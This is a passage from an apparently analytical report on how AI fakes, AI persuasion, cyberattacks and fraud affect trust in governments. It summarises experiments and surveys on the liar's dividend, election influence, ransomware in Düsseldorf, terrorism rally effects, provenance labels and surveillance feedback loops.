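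Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians benefit from calling true scandals false. They ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read a transcript or watched a video of one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, saying something offensive or embarrassing in a real scandal. In most of the experiments, the politician then either stayed silent or called the story false. One version of the denial stressed that nobody can be sure what is true any more, and another blamed political opponents.

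Claiming that a written report was fake raised support for the politician by an average of 0.17 standard deviations when the politician appealed to uncertainty, and by 0.21 when the politician attacked opponents. In the first experiment, 44 per cent of participants opposed a politician who stayed silent, compared with 32 to 34 per cent who opposed one who claimed the report was fake. Even supporters of the other party became slightly less opposed.

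Falsely dismissing a real video as fake mostly failed to help politicians. Only one of four tests found a gain, of 0.14 standard deviations, when politicians blamed their opponents in November 2022. By then only 8 per cent of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22 per cent in early 2021. Schiff and colleagues mention this as one possible reason for the gain, along with the partisan mood just after an election. The tests took place before most people could make a convincing fake themselves, so it would be unwise to assume that a video persuades as well now.

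One of the experiments raises doubts about how much fakes contribute to the liar's dividend, the support politicians gain by falsely calling a true story misinformation. This claim earned more support than an apology, but its lead over a plain denial was too small to distinguish from chance. Politicians denied true stories long before deepfakes. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that today's liars may gain no more than earlier ones did, or that plain denials may have become more believable, and the experiments can't be used to determine which explanation is right.

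The false claims also did not lower people's trust in the media compared with silence. Trust was lower after the false claims than after an apology, but an apology confirms that the press was right, which may have raised trust. In the four experiments that compared the claims with silence, only 23 to 33 per cent of participants in the silent group trusted the media, so trust had little room to fall. The effect of a single lie from a politician is also weak evidence of what years of such lies might do.

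The liar's dividend may do more damage by making institutions less trustworthy. A minister who expects to be able to dismiss a real recording as fake has less reason to refuse a bribe. The public would then be right to trust ministers less, and the remedy would have to come from courts and auditors who can establish what happened.

### How persuasive AI has become

Falsehoods can spread through conversation as well as through fakes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, British participants rated a political position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing.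 The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral subject did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than coached debaters. Across groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did.

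Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' impression that the persuader had lied or made things up. In the formula above, someone who cannot tell fakes from genuine items rejects both equally often, so *d* equals *r*. The chance that an item she accepts is genuine is then 1 − *f*, the same as if she had not checked at all.

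These results concern belief more than doubt, and the effects faded. When the researchers asked 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect in this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When people could donate to Save the Children from a £1 bonus, the AI raised donations by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

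A campaign to turn people against a court or an electoral commission would thus have to keep talking to them. The coordinated AI personas described earlier could hold these conversations, but the campaign would still have to get strangers to join in. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the conversations in their study lasted a median of 14 minutes, which is hard to achieve with people who are not being paid to take a survey.

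### What happened in elections

Effects outside the laboratory have been much harder to find. The best-documented case is the Russian Twitter operation of 2016, whose posts went overwhelmingly to 1 per cent of users. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) combined repeated surveys of 1,496 American users with the posts that appeared in their feeds. In the last month of the election campaign, the average user's feed contained about 4 posts a day from the Russian accounts, 35 from American politicians and 106 from national news media. Strong Republicans received roughly nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents, so the operation mainly reached people who already favoured the candidate it supported.

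Eady and colleagues found no sign that the posts changed opinions or made the candidates seem further apart. Their best estimate is that the posts changed Trump's vote by −0.18 percentage points, with a 90 per cent interval from −1.15 to 0.78. The study was observational, so other differences between users could hide or mimic an effect. It also did not measure confidence in elections. Eady and colleagues explicitly leave open whether the campaign damaged Americans' faith in their electoral system, perhaps more through the reaction to its discovery than through the posts themselves.

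Generative AI does not seem to have changed this in 2024. Up to 20,000 New Hampshire voters received calls in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. But *The AI Election Panic*, an opinion piece in Tech Policy Press, reports that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found no significant evidence that AI altered election results that year.

Simon and Altay had expected this because voters have long-standing loyalties, see far more messages than they can attend to, and discount claims from people they distrust. An analysis of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections estimated the average effect on voters' choices at zero. Another experiment removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and detected no change in turnout, polarisation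 or belief that the election was legitimate. If well-funded professional campaigns barely change voters' choices, a forger with a better video generator probably cannot either.

Simon and Altay apply similar reasoning to doubt. People judge a video by its source as well as its realism, so even many realistic fakes need not affect their trust in a broadcaster they know. Photoshop made convincing forgeries easy decades ago, and people still largely trust photographs. Simon and Altay accept that people may become more sceptical of new information online, but expect them to become choosier about their sources instead of doubting everything. The *Süddeutsche* experiment fits this prediction. The weak point is that people who become choosier can still choose badly, for example by turning from the health ministry to a charismatic streamer.

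Voters in the US midterm elections of November 2026 get their information differently from voters in these earlier cases. Three months before the vote, Hendrix (2026) observed in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that millions of people were using chatbots both to look up election information and to produce it. He was interviewing Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute that had just examined whether AI reduces or worsens election disinformation. Private conversations with a chatbot do not appear in social media feeds, so the method Eady and colleagues used in 2016 would miss them.

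Election results are a poor measure of doubt. If fakes made every voter equally less confident in what the candidates say, the same candidate might still win by the same margin. The lack of an effect on results is therefore strong evidence against mass persuasion but only weak evidence against a general loss of trust.

### Why experiments and elections can disagree

Several features of experiments make their effects larger than those in ordinary life. Participants have to look at the material, while social media users scroll past most of it. Schiff and colleagues showed the scandal and the denial almost together, whereas a real denial may arrive after opinions have hardened. They also removed news organisations' logos from their videos, which took away a cue people normally use. Experimenters usually ask their questions within minutes, before the effect has had time to fade.

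Experiments can also miss harm because they measure only the effect of seeing one more fake. They compare people who saw a fake during the study with people who did not, but both groups have lived for years in a world with fakes. If that experience has already made everyone warier, the comparison will not show it.

A slow effect may also be too small for any single study to detect. As a rough rule, an experiment needs about 16/*e*² people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of *e* standard deviations. That means 400 people per group for an effect of 0.2, about the size of the liar's dividend, and 40,000 per group for an effect of 0.02, which is far more than Schiff and colleagues recruited across all five of their experiments.

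Whether such a tiny effect matters depends on how quickly it fades. If each exposure has an effect *e*, and a share *k* of it survives until the next exposure, repeated exposures build up to a total of *e*/(1 − *k*). One possible rate comes from the persuasion study, in which 14 per cent of the AI's effect remained after about ten months. If the effect faded by the same proportion every month, 82 per cent would survive each month. With a monthly exposure worth 0.02 standard deviations, the total would then level off at about 0.11, which few people would notice. With a weekly exposure, it would level off at about 0.45, a substantial fall in trust.

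This calculation applies a figure for political opinions to trust, and it assumes that the fiftieth fake has the same effect as the first. People may instead get used to fakes and react less. The example still shows that short studies with null results cannot rule out a slow decline in trust, and that a small laboratory effect is not enough to establish one. To test for such a decline, researchers would have to reduce people's exposure to fakes for many months and see whether their trust recovers.

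### Provenance, labels and training

Anything that helps people accept genuine items without accepting more fakes would weaken this link. Simple correction can help. In one experiment by Schiff and colleagues, a fact-check that rejected the politician's false claim erased his gain from it, although that gain was small to begin with.

Signed provenance data are meant to make checking unnecessary for much genuine content. A camera or editing program computes a digital fingerprint of a file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can then use software to confirm who signed the file and whether it has changed since. The signature does not show that the scene was real, because a person can point a signing camera at a staged event.

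Signatures that show content is genuine help the people who have them, but may make unsigned content harder to believe. Suppose 300 of 1,000 items are fake, and 80 per cent of the 700 genuine ones carry a signature that forgers cannot copy. Readers can safely accept those 560. Among the 440 unsigned items, 68 per cent are fake, compared with 30 per cent of all items. A reader who catches 60 per cent of fakes and rejects 10 per cent of genuine items will accept 126 genuine unsigned items and 120 fakes, so almost half of the unsigned items she accepts are fake. A broadcaster would gain from such a system, but a bystander who films police violence on an old phone that cannot sign the video would find it harder to convince anyone.

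Feng and colleagues tested how provenance information affects trust in images among 595 people in the United States and Britain in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023). The information often made participants doubt deceptive images, as intended, but when it was incomplete or invalid, some also disbelieved honest ones. Platforms and apps can strip this information from a file when someone uploads it, so incomplete records could be common.

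A different weakness of labels on AI-generated content is that readers take "made with AI" to mean "unreliable". In Altay and Gilardi's *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even If True or Human-Made* (2024), 4,976 people in the United States and Britain saw headlines with and without such a label. The label lowered belief in both true and false headlines, even when a human had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". Labels also seem to do little to reduce persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which telling people that AI had written a message did not make it less convincing.

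Media-literacy training teaches people to recognise false content themselves. Guess and colleagues tested a short list of tips from Facebook in *A Digital Media Literacy Intervention Increases Discernment Between Mainstream and False News* (2020). The tips widened the gap between belief in mainstream headlines and belief in false ones by 26.5 per cent in the United States and by 17.5 per cent among educated Indians online, but had no such effect in a sample from rural India.

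People can get better at telling true news from false while also becoming more doubtful of true news. This happens if, for example, belief in false news falls by ten points and belief in true news falls by three. In *Prominent Misinformation Interventions Reduce Misperceptions but Increase Scepticism* (2024), Hoes and colleagues tested fact-checks, literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three reduced belief in false statements, but also in true ones.

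How much this matters depends again on the share of items that are fake. Suppose training raises *d*, the share of fakes that people reject, from 60 to 70 per cent, and *r*, the share of genuine items they reject, from 10 to 13 per cent. Where 30 per cent of items are fake, people reject 30 more fakes and 21 more genuine items per thousand, which is probably worthwhile. Where 1 per cent are fake, they reject one more fake and about 30 more genuine items. Training that suits a channel full of scams could therefore do harm if people become equally suspicious of a public broadcaster or an emergency service.

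Training can also focus on what deserves trust. In *Media Literacy Tips Promoting Reliable News Improve Discernment and Enhance Trust in Traditional Media* (2024), Altay, De Angelis and Hoes gave some of their 3,919 American participants advice on recognising reliable news, and others the usual advice on spotting falsehoods. Both kinds helped people tell true news from false, and the advice about reliable news also increased trust in traditional media. Such advice lowers *r* directly, so it remains useful even where fakes are rare. It only works if the sources it recommends are reliable.

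## How cyberattacks and fraud change confidence in government

Fake content affects what people believe, but cyberattacks and fraud also make them lose things such as their savings or a scheduled operation, and they look for someone to hold responsible. Whether they trust the government less depends on how they interpret what happened.

### From an attack to a loss of confidence

In the invented country, an intruder locked a hospital's registration system for nine days. For this to lower trust in the state, people first have to notice it. The patients will, but residents of the next county may not. They then have to blame someone, which could be the intruder, the hospital's managers, a software supplier, the employee who opened the wrong attachment or the government. People who hold public bodies responsible then judge the response, and may see nine days of working on paper as incompetence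 or as a sign that staff coped. Finally, they have to generalise from one hospital's computers to the health service, and from there to the state.

The process can stop at any of these points. A small attack gets little news coverage, a known culprit draws blame away from the authorities, and a quick recovery gives people less to complain about. People may also judge each institution separately. Naegel, Nivette and Czymara (2024), in *Do jihadist terrorist attacks cause changes in institutional trust*, found that after an Islamist murdered the film-maker Theo van Gogh in 2004, people in the Netherlands trusted parliament more, but not the police, the legal system or politicians. Trust can presumably also fall in one institution without falling in the others.

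### A ransomware attack in Düsseldorf

On the night of 9 September 2020, ransomware locked thirty servers at Düsseldorf University Hospital. Staff transferred a 78-year-old patient who needed an emergency operation to a hospital 30 kilometres away, and she died soon afterwards. When police told the attackers that they had hit a hospital, the attackers handed over a digital key and disappeared.

To study how this attack affected public opinion, Gomez and Shandler surveyed 707 residents of the surrounding state, North Rhine-Westphalia, about a week after news coverage peaked. They asked which of several events had recently happened in Düsseldorf. People who knew about the attack differed from the others in age, gender and income, so the researchers matched similar people in the two groups, which left a sample of 595, of whom 54 per cent knew about the attack. Everyone rated, from 1 to 6, how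 confident they were that the German government and security agencies could prevent future cyberattacks.

Those who knew about the attack were 0.2 points less confident, with an uncertainty range of about 0.02 to 0.37. The other 46 per cent had not noticed the attack, so the average loss across the whole sample was about 0.11 points on a scale five points wide. The attack was also unusually prominent, with headlines linking it to a death. Fewer people would hear about most low-intensity attacks.

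Gomez and Shandler explain the drop through emotions. People who knew about the attack felt more anger and more dread, meaning apprehension about the harm that might follow. Anger was associated with more confidence in the government and dread with less, and the effect of dread was nearly three times as large per point. But people who knew about the attack felt 0.49 points more anger and only 0.16 points more dread. Anger therefore raised confidence by 0.067 points, and dread lowered it by 0.061. Because these effects nearly cancel, the two emotions explain almost none of the 0.2-point drop.

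One possible explanation is that people who follow the news closely both heard about the attack and already had less faith in the government's computer security. Matching removes only measured differences, and nobody had asked these people about their confidence before the attack. *The Insidious Political Consequences of Cyberattacks*, an article by Shandler's research group in Political Violence at a Glance, calls the loss of trust "precipitous and enduring". But 0.2 points is too small a loss to call precipitous, and a single survey taken within a month of the attack cannot show that the loss endured.

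The survey also asked only about protection from cyberattacks. A person can doubt that the state can stop hackers and still expect it to pay pensions and run fair courts. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether failures of computer security make people distrust the state in general.

Other research is mixed. Gomez and Shandler cite a 2017 experiment in which Gross and colleagues showed people simulated news clips. Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and conventional terrorism had similar effects on confidence in the government's ability to prevent further attacks. *Cyberattacks Shake Voters' Trust in Elections, Regardless of Party* (2025), an essay on Schneier on Security co-written by Shandler, reports a loss of trust among supporters of both sides. *Trust at Risk* (2024), Gomez and Shandler's follow-up to the Düsseldorf study, examines proximity to cyberattacks. Because Shandler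 contributed to so much of this work, a replication by an independent team would be especially valuable.

### Whether fraud victims lose trust

Fraud is far more common than attacks on hospitals, but there is less evidence on how it affects victims' trust. Two related findings from research on cyberattacks conflict. Kostyuk and Wayne (2021), cited by Gomez and Shandler, found that people who had personally experienced cyberattacks were more likely to expect another one and regarded government help as futile. In the Düsseldorf survey, however, past experience of cybercrime made no significant difference to people's confidence in the government. That survey included past experience only as a control, and cybercrime covers much more than fraud, so the result does not establish whether fraud affects victims' trust.

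Comparing victims with other people could easily mislead. Trusting people may be more willing to talk to a stranger on the phone, and so more likely to become victims. For example, future victims might start with an average trust in strangers of 60 out of 100, while everyone else averages 50. If the fraud lowers the victims' average to 50, a survey taken afterwards will show no difference between the groups, even though the victims' trust fell by ten points. The bias can also run the other way for trust in institutions. People who already distrust banks may keep their money in places where it is easier to steal, and researchers who surveyed them only afterwards would wrongly attribute their distrust to the fraud. To avoid both errors, researchers would have to interview a large group, wait until some became victims, and interview everyone again.

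Such a study would need separate questions about strangers, banks, the police and the government, because a fraud could affect trust in each differently. A grandmother who paid bail money to a cloned voice might trust callers less, her bank more if it refunded her, and the police less if they never called her back. Only the last change would directly lower trust in institutions. The total effect on a society would also depend on how many people hear about her experience, since relatives may become suspicious without losing money themselves.

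### Attacks that raise trust

Attacks sometimes make people trust their government more, which political scientists call the "rally-round-the-flag" effect. In an emergency, people want security and tend to set aside their differences, and opposition politicians may stop criticising the government for a while. This effect is the most serious evidence against the second link in the argument about trust.

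The largest collection of results on this effect comes from Godefroidt (2023), in *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens’ Political Attitudes*. She conducted a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies statistically. It included 326 studies of more than 400,000 people in about 30 countries, published or circulated between 1985 and 2020. Terrorism went with slightly more hostility towards outsiders (a correlation of 0.126), slightly more conservative views (0.131) and a slightly stronger rally effect (0.090). A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The rally effect includes patriotism and support for leaders as well as political trust, and it varied greatly between groups of studies:

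| Studies of the rally effect | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| All studies | 0.090 |
| United States | 0.155 |
| Israel | 0.004 |
| Other countries | 0.053 |
| About the attacks of 11 September 2001 | 0.224 |
| Not about those attacks | 0.061 |

Suppose people rate their government from 0 to 100, their answers typically differ from the average by 27 points, and half of them experience an attack. A correlation of 0.224 then corresponds to a rise of about 12 points in that half, and one of 0.061 to a rise of about 3 points. The effect was especially large for support of President George W. Bush. Godefroidt also found signs of publication bias in the research on rallies. Studies that found no effect may have been less likely to be published, so the true average may be smaller still.

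Naegel and colleagues avoided publication bias by analysing the raw data. They looked for deadly jihadist attacks that happened while the European Social Survey, a large international opinion survey, was conducting interviews in the same country. In each of eight cases, they compared people interviewed before and after the attack. Average trust in parliament rose by 0.14 points on a scale from 0 to 10, too little to rule out chance, and trust in the police and the legal system did not rise.

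The averages combine attacks that had very different effects. After the attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo in 2015, trust rose in every institution studied except the legal system. After the bombing of a Moscow airport in 2011, Russians trusted the police and the legal system less. Terrorism can thus raise trust in institutions substantially, but it does not do so reliably.

Researchers know little about how long a rally lasts. Only 7 per cent of the studies in Godefroidt's collection followed changes over time. Naegel and colleagues found effects of about the same size in the European data whether they included two or five weeks after the attack, but the interviews seldom continued for more than a few months. A rally that disappeared after a year would do little to offset a slow decline in trust.

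Even so, the rally effect complicates the simple claim that attacks lower trust, because these attacks did not. One possible explanation is that a single terrible event affects trust differently from a continuing series of small ones.

### What changes when attacks keep coming

There are three competing predictions about how repeated attacks affect trust in government. If people rally around the government after each attack, trust could hold steady or even rise. If they get used to attacks (habituation), each attack will have less effect than the one before. If they wear out, as the idea of disaster fatigue suggests, later attacks will do more damage or people will take longer to recover.

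Over time, the total loss of trust depends heavily on how much trust recovers between attacks. Suppose each attack lowers trust by 2 points out of 100, and half of the accumulated loss remains when the next attack comes. Repeated attacks then lower trust by at most 4 points. If fatigue slows recovery so that 90 per cent of the loss remains, the total can reach 20 points, even though each attack still lowers trust by only 2 points. Habituation has the opposite effect, reducing the total by shrinking the loss from each attack. Surveys taken in the week after each attack would measure the 2-point loss but could miss the change in recovery.

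The best evidence on repetition comes from *Does Islamist Terrorism Still Affect Political Attitudes?*, in which Germann, Godefroidt and Mendez updated Godefroidt's collection and analysed 837 estimates from 24 Western countries. They found almost no decline in reactions to Islamist terrorism between 2001 and 2019 after allowing for differences between the studies. The unadjusted estimates did fall, as habituation would predict, but 63 per cent of the studies before 2005 took place in the United States, where effects are larger, compared with 22 per cent of later ones. The number of earlier attacks also made little difference to reactions.

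Germann and colleagues then compared two similar attacks on London Bridge, in June 2017 and November 2019. Both happened during election campaigns, when tens of thousands of people were using a website that matched their opinions with those of the parties. The researchers compared people who used it in the three days before each attack with those who used it in the three days after. The 2017 attack raised identification with England by 0.07 to 0.10 standard deviations, and the 2019 attack raised it by 0.07 to 0.09. Support for tough security policies rose after both attacks, though by somewhat less in 2019. These effects were still visible on election day, five days after the first attack and about two weeks after the second.

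So people in Britain neither stopped reacting nor reacted more strongly. But feeling English differs from trusting the government, and Germann and colleagues acknowledge that terrorism in Western countries may be too rare for people to get used to it. Someone who receives three fraudulent messages a week is in a very different position from someone who hears about two terrorist attacks a year.

Gomez and Shandler observe that minor cyberattacks are so common that the public has begun to get used to them, but they also expect a long series of prominent attacks to convince people that the authorities cannot cope. Habituation and distrust can occur together. Someone who barely reacts to the fortieth theft of customer data may have concluded after the fifth that nobody protects their records. A study of their reaction to the fortieth theft would find no effect, because their trust had already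 fallen.

Research on natural disasters gives more support to the idea of fatigue. Valerie Ingham and colleagues define community disaster fatigue as a decline in a community's functioning, well-being and ability to recover when repeated disasters exhaust its resources. Giving Compass reports that social networks in such communities weaken and the strain on local government grows. These harms to resilience and to ties between neighbours are relevant to the later steps of the argument as well as to trust.

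An Australian study, which its researchers describe in InSight+ (2025), measured part of this process by following people whose homes were damaged by floods, bushfires or cyclones. Their mental health declined more severely with each further disaster. This shows that living through one disaster does not necessarily make the next easier to bear. However, the study did not measure trust, and a destroyed home is a much greater loss than most frauds cause.

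Inside Climate News' *What Happens When Extreme Weather Becomes a Cycle You Can't Escape* describes Del Rio, an American community that flooded again after Hurricane Helene, and reports that exhaustion from repeated disasters can also deter people from evacuating. In the invented flood, some of the eighty thousand people who received the emergency text might believe it but stay at home because they are exhausted, which an observer could mistake for distrust.

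Georgia Tech's *Psychological Fallout* (2025) describes a two-year study, funded by the US military's research agency, DARPA, that aims to test the effect of repeated cyberattacks directly. Shandler exposes several thousand people to simulated attacks and asks how secure they feel. The participants know that the attacks are not real, and they lose no money or medical appointments. If their confidence falls anyway, the study will provide the first direct support for the argument that repeated attacks erode trust. If it does not fall, the simulations may have been too mild.

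### Attacks without a visible enemy

Terrorism is an imperfect guide to fraud and computer failures. After a bombing, a whole country mourns the same event and usually has a perpetrator to condemn. Fraud lacks many of the conditions for a rally in support for the government, because it happens to one household at a time, often without anyone else knowing, and national leaders do not give speeches about individual cases.

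Gomez and Shandler also note that people know roughly how to protect themselves from a rocket or a knife, but many feel helpless against a cyberattack they do not understand. They add that people rarely learn for certain who was behind a cyberattack. This uncertainty makes it harder for people to unite against the attacker. In another of Shandler's studies, described by Georgia Tech, 2,025 participants had to decide how their country should respond when intelligence services were, for example, 70 per cent certain that China was responsible.

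The identity of the attacker may also matter. Godefroidt found a rally effect of only 0.054 after non-Islamist terrorism, which she could not distinguish from zero. She had too few such studies to establish that the effect is smaller than after Islamist terrorism. If it is, governments should expect little extra support after a fraud wave run by anonymous criminals or a power failure caused by a faulty update.

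In the Düsseldorf survey, people who knew about the attack were clearly angrier than those who did not, even though nobody had publicly identified the attackers when the interviews took place. Angrier people also tended to have more confidence in the government. An attack can therefore anger people who don't know who carried it out, but they may direct that anger at the hospital or the ministry if the service stays down and nobody explains why. The research on terrorism is good reason to doubt that every attack lowers trust, but much weaker reason to expect small, anonymous attacks to raise it.

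### What protects confidence

Restoring a service quickly limits the harm and gives people less time to get angry. A hospital that reopens its registration desk after one day will postpone far fewer operations than one that takes nine days. When a failure at one software supplier disables many hospitals at once, researchers could test how recovery speed affects trust by surveying patients at hospitals that recovered on different days. The comparison would be fairest if recovery time depended on something like the order in which the supplier's technicians arrived, since badly run hospitals may both recover slowly and have less trusting patients to begin with.

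*Trust, Governance, and Climate Disasters in the Indo-Pacific* (Akhtar, 2026) examines the aftermath of Australian bushfires and argues that disputes over preparedness and accountability can weaken public trust even where the emergency services are capable. Similarly, after a cyberattack, a hospital that restores its computers overnight may still face months of argument over why it had no working backups.

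Compensation repairs the financial loss and shows victims that someone takes responsibility. Marketing researchers use the term "service recovery paradox" for cases in which a customer ends up more satisfied after a well-handled failure than if nothing had gone wrong. The same may not be true of citizens, who cannot switch to another tax office. It also matters who pays, because a bank's refund may protect trust in the bank while the victim still thinks the police did nothing. If a law made banks refund fraud victims from a fixed date, researchers could compare people defrauded shortly before and shortly after that date.

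Some direct evidence suggests that candour after an attack helps limit the loss of confidence. In Düsseldorf, people who knew more details of the attack felt less dread and showed a smaller loss of confidence. Gomez and Shandler conclude that leaders should release more information after an attack, since people who understand its limits find it less frightening. But only 15 per cent of those who knew about the attack, or roughly 48 people, knew all the details the survey asked about. They had also informed themselves, so they may have been calmer or better educated to begin with. An experiment that gave some people a full explanation and others a brief statement would be a better test.

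Gomez and Shandler also suggest that governments may want to encourage anger instead of letting dread spread. This advice is riskier. They found only that angry people had more confidence in government, which does not show that making people angry would raise their confidence. Anger also increases support for retaliation, possibly against the wrong country. Even if the tactic worked, it would raise trust without making the government more trustworthy.

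Officials find it hard to be candid in the first days after an attack, when investigators may not know who broke in or what they took. Schneier on Security argues that officials should build confidence before an attack, because afterwards people already have doubts. A hospital could, for example, publish how it would work without computers and how patients could check their appointments. An official who announces early in an attack that no records are missing, then has to correct herself four days later, gains little by speaking quickly. She can avoid this by stating what investigators have confirmed, what they are still checking and when she will next report.

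## How governments and citizens come to distrust each other

Officials who communicate well after an attack can still lose public trust through what they do next. In the invented country, parliament required people to identify themselves before posting online. A government can also monitor private messages, order platforms to remove posts, or keep quiet about what went wrong. Any of these may be reasonable, but a citizen who resents being watched may trust the government less, stop reporting scams to the police, and look for a way around the identity check. Officials then see fewer reports and more evasion, and ask for stronger powers.

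Officials can come to distrust citizens even without a crackdown. Once software can write ten thousand letters in an afternoon, a ministry has reason to doubt that the letters it receives come from real people. If it therefore answers fewer of them, real people who get no reply may conclude that the government is ignoring them.

### A model of the loop

Let *x* be the public's distrust of the government and *y* the intrusiveness of the government's response, both on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose that

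*x* = *a* + *b* × *y*

*y* = *c* + *d* × *x*

Here *a* is the distrust people would feel if the government took no intrusive measures, and *c* is the level of control it would impose on a public that trusted it completely. Each point of intrusion adds *b* points of distrust, and each point of distrust adds *d* points of intrusion. Substituting the second equation into the first gives *x* = *a* + *bc* + *bd* × *x*, so distrust settles at

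*x* = (*a* + *bc*) / (1 − *bd*)

provided that *bd* is below 1. With *a* and *c* both at 10, distrust settles at 20 if *b* and *d* are 0.5, and at 100 if they are 0.9. The product *bd* plays the same part as *r* in the earlier example of a scandal, so at 1 or more distrust has no resting point.

In the model, a government in the worse position would reduce distrust more by halving *b* than by halving *a*. Halving *a* to 5, perhaps by preventing attacks, would lower distrust from 100 to 74. Halving *b* to 0.45 instead, by making controls less offensive to the people who live under them, would lower it to 24.

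Nobody has measured *b* or *d* for AI attacks. Both may vary with the government's measure, the country and the level of distrust. If people find strong measures reassuring, *b* could be negative. With *b* at −0.5 and *d* at 0.5, distrust would settle at 4, below the 10 it would be if the government did nothing.

Economists have found a similar loop in business regulation. In *Regulation and Distrust* (2010), Philippe Aghion and colleagues showed that countries where people trust each other less tend to regulate more, and that people in those countries want more government intervention even when they believe the government is corrupt. In their model, distrust creates demand for regulation, and regulation discourages people from learning to trust. This supports the idea that *d* is positive, but the study compared countries and mainly concerned trust between people, so it is weak evidence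 of how one government would react to a wave of fraud.

### Why an attacker may want a crackdown

Some attackers may want the government to overreact, a strategy Kydd and Walter call provocation in *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006). Terrorists who want to overthrow a government usually hate it far more than their neighbours do. So they try to goad it into a military response that harms civilians in their home territory, to convince moderates that the government is as bad as the terrorists claim. For years, the Spanish government responded to attacks from the Basque separatist group ETA by repressing the Basque community. This turned many Basques against the government, including some who did not condone the attacks.

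Kydd and Walter, drawing on work by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Eric Dickson, argue that a government's response to an attack changes people's minds because they learn from it how much the government cares about their welfare. If it could have pursued only the attackers but chose to punish a whole community, they learn that it cares little.

Provocation works only against governments capable of what Kydd and Walter call "middling levels of brutality". A government that never punishes indiscriminately cannot be provoked, and one willing to commit genocide would destroy the people the terrorists hope to win over. Democracies may be easier to provoke than other states. Voters want to see their government act, but they cannot see it infiltrating a cell or sharing intelligence, so leaders may choose cruder, more visible measures.

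The comparison with AI attacks is only an analogy. An identity check is much milder than soldiers in a village, and a foreign intelligence service may have no local community that it wants to win over. But citizens can still learn about a government from its response. In the invented country, supporters of the losing party took the identity law as evidence that the government wanted to silence them. For a state that wants to divide a rival's population, that reaction is part of the gain *v* in the earlier formula for when an attack is worthwhile, so a forged video could be worth making even if it fools hardly anyone.

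Most fraudsters don't want to provoke a crackdown, because they want money and restrictions on anonymous accounts would hurt their business. Provocation also doesn't guarantee success for attackers who do want a crackdown. Forest (2024) writes in *Terrorism and Overreaction* that a government that overreacts can "in theory" drive people towards a terrorist group. ETA, for example, disbanded in 2018 without winning an independent Basque state.

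### Surveillance, restrictions and secrecy

The clearest evidence of how surveillance affects citizens comes from 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how extensively the US National Security Agency monitored communications. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) compared views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after the revelations. Views fell abruptly, by roughly a fifth or more depending on the method. Some people seem to have avoided legal, harmless reading because they feared it might look suspicious.

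People can censor themselves without trusting the government less. In *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some participants that the government might monitor their online activity, then asked whether they would comment on a political post. Those who accepted the monitoring as necessary became less willing to speak when they thought most others disagreed with them. Surveillance can therefore keep officials from hearing honest opinions before any survey shows a decline in trust.

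South Korea tried an identity rule much like the invented one. From 2007, it required large websites to verify who their users were before letting them post. The rule was meant to curb online abuse, but it also gave websites a reason to collect the kind of data that fraudsters want. In 2011, hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of two popular services, Nate and Cyworld. The Constitutional Court struck the rule down the following year, finding no clear evidence that it had reduced illegal posts.

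Secrecy can lower trust even when officials withhold information to keep people calm. Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues tested this with more than 13,000 Danes and Americans in *Transparent Communication About Negative Features of COVID-19 Vaccines Decreases Acceptance but Increases Trust* (2021). Some participants read a clear description of a vaccine's drawbacks, while others read vague reassurance. The vague version lowered trust in the health authorities and encouraged belief in conspiracy theories, without making people more willing to accept the vaccine. Openness raised trust but made people less willing to accept the vaccine, so an official who cares only about the short term can still be tempted to say little.

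### When strong measures raise trust

Intrusive measures do not always increase distrust, contrary to the model's assumption. In March 2020, many European governments confined people to their homes, a far greater intrusion than an identity check. Damien Bol and colleagues, who happened to be running a survey in 15 countries at the time, compared people who answered shortly before their country's lockdown with people who answered shortly after (*The Effect of COVID-19 Lockdowns on Political Support*, 2021). The later group trusted their government slightly more and were slightly more satisfied with democracy.

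The lockdown may not have caused the rise in trust. Dominik Schraff analysed Dutch data in *Political Trust During the Covid-19 Pandemic* (2021) and found that trust rose with the number of infections. On this reading, frightened people were rallying to their institutions, as they sometimes do after terrorist attacks, and might have done so under a milder policy. Even so, a severe restriction did not prevent trust from rising.

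How people react to a measure also depends on how much they already trusted the government. Darren Davis and Brian Silver surveyed Americans soon after the attacks of September 2001 for *Civil Liberties vs. Security* (2004). People who felt more threatened were more willing to give up civil liberties for security, but those who distrusted the federal government were much less willing. The same surveillance law could therefore reassure the public in a trusting country and anger it in a distrustful one. If so, *b* rises as trust falls, and a country that has already lost much trust is closer to the point where the loop runs away.

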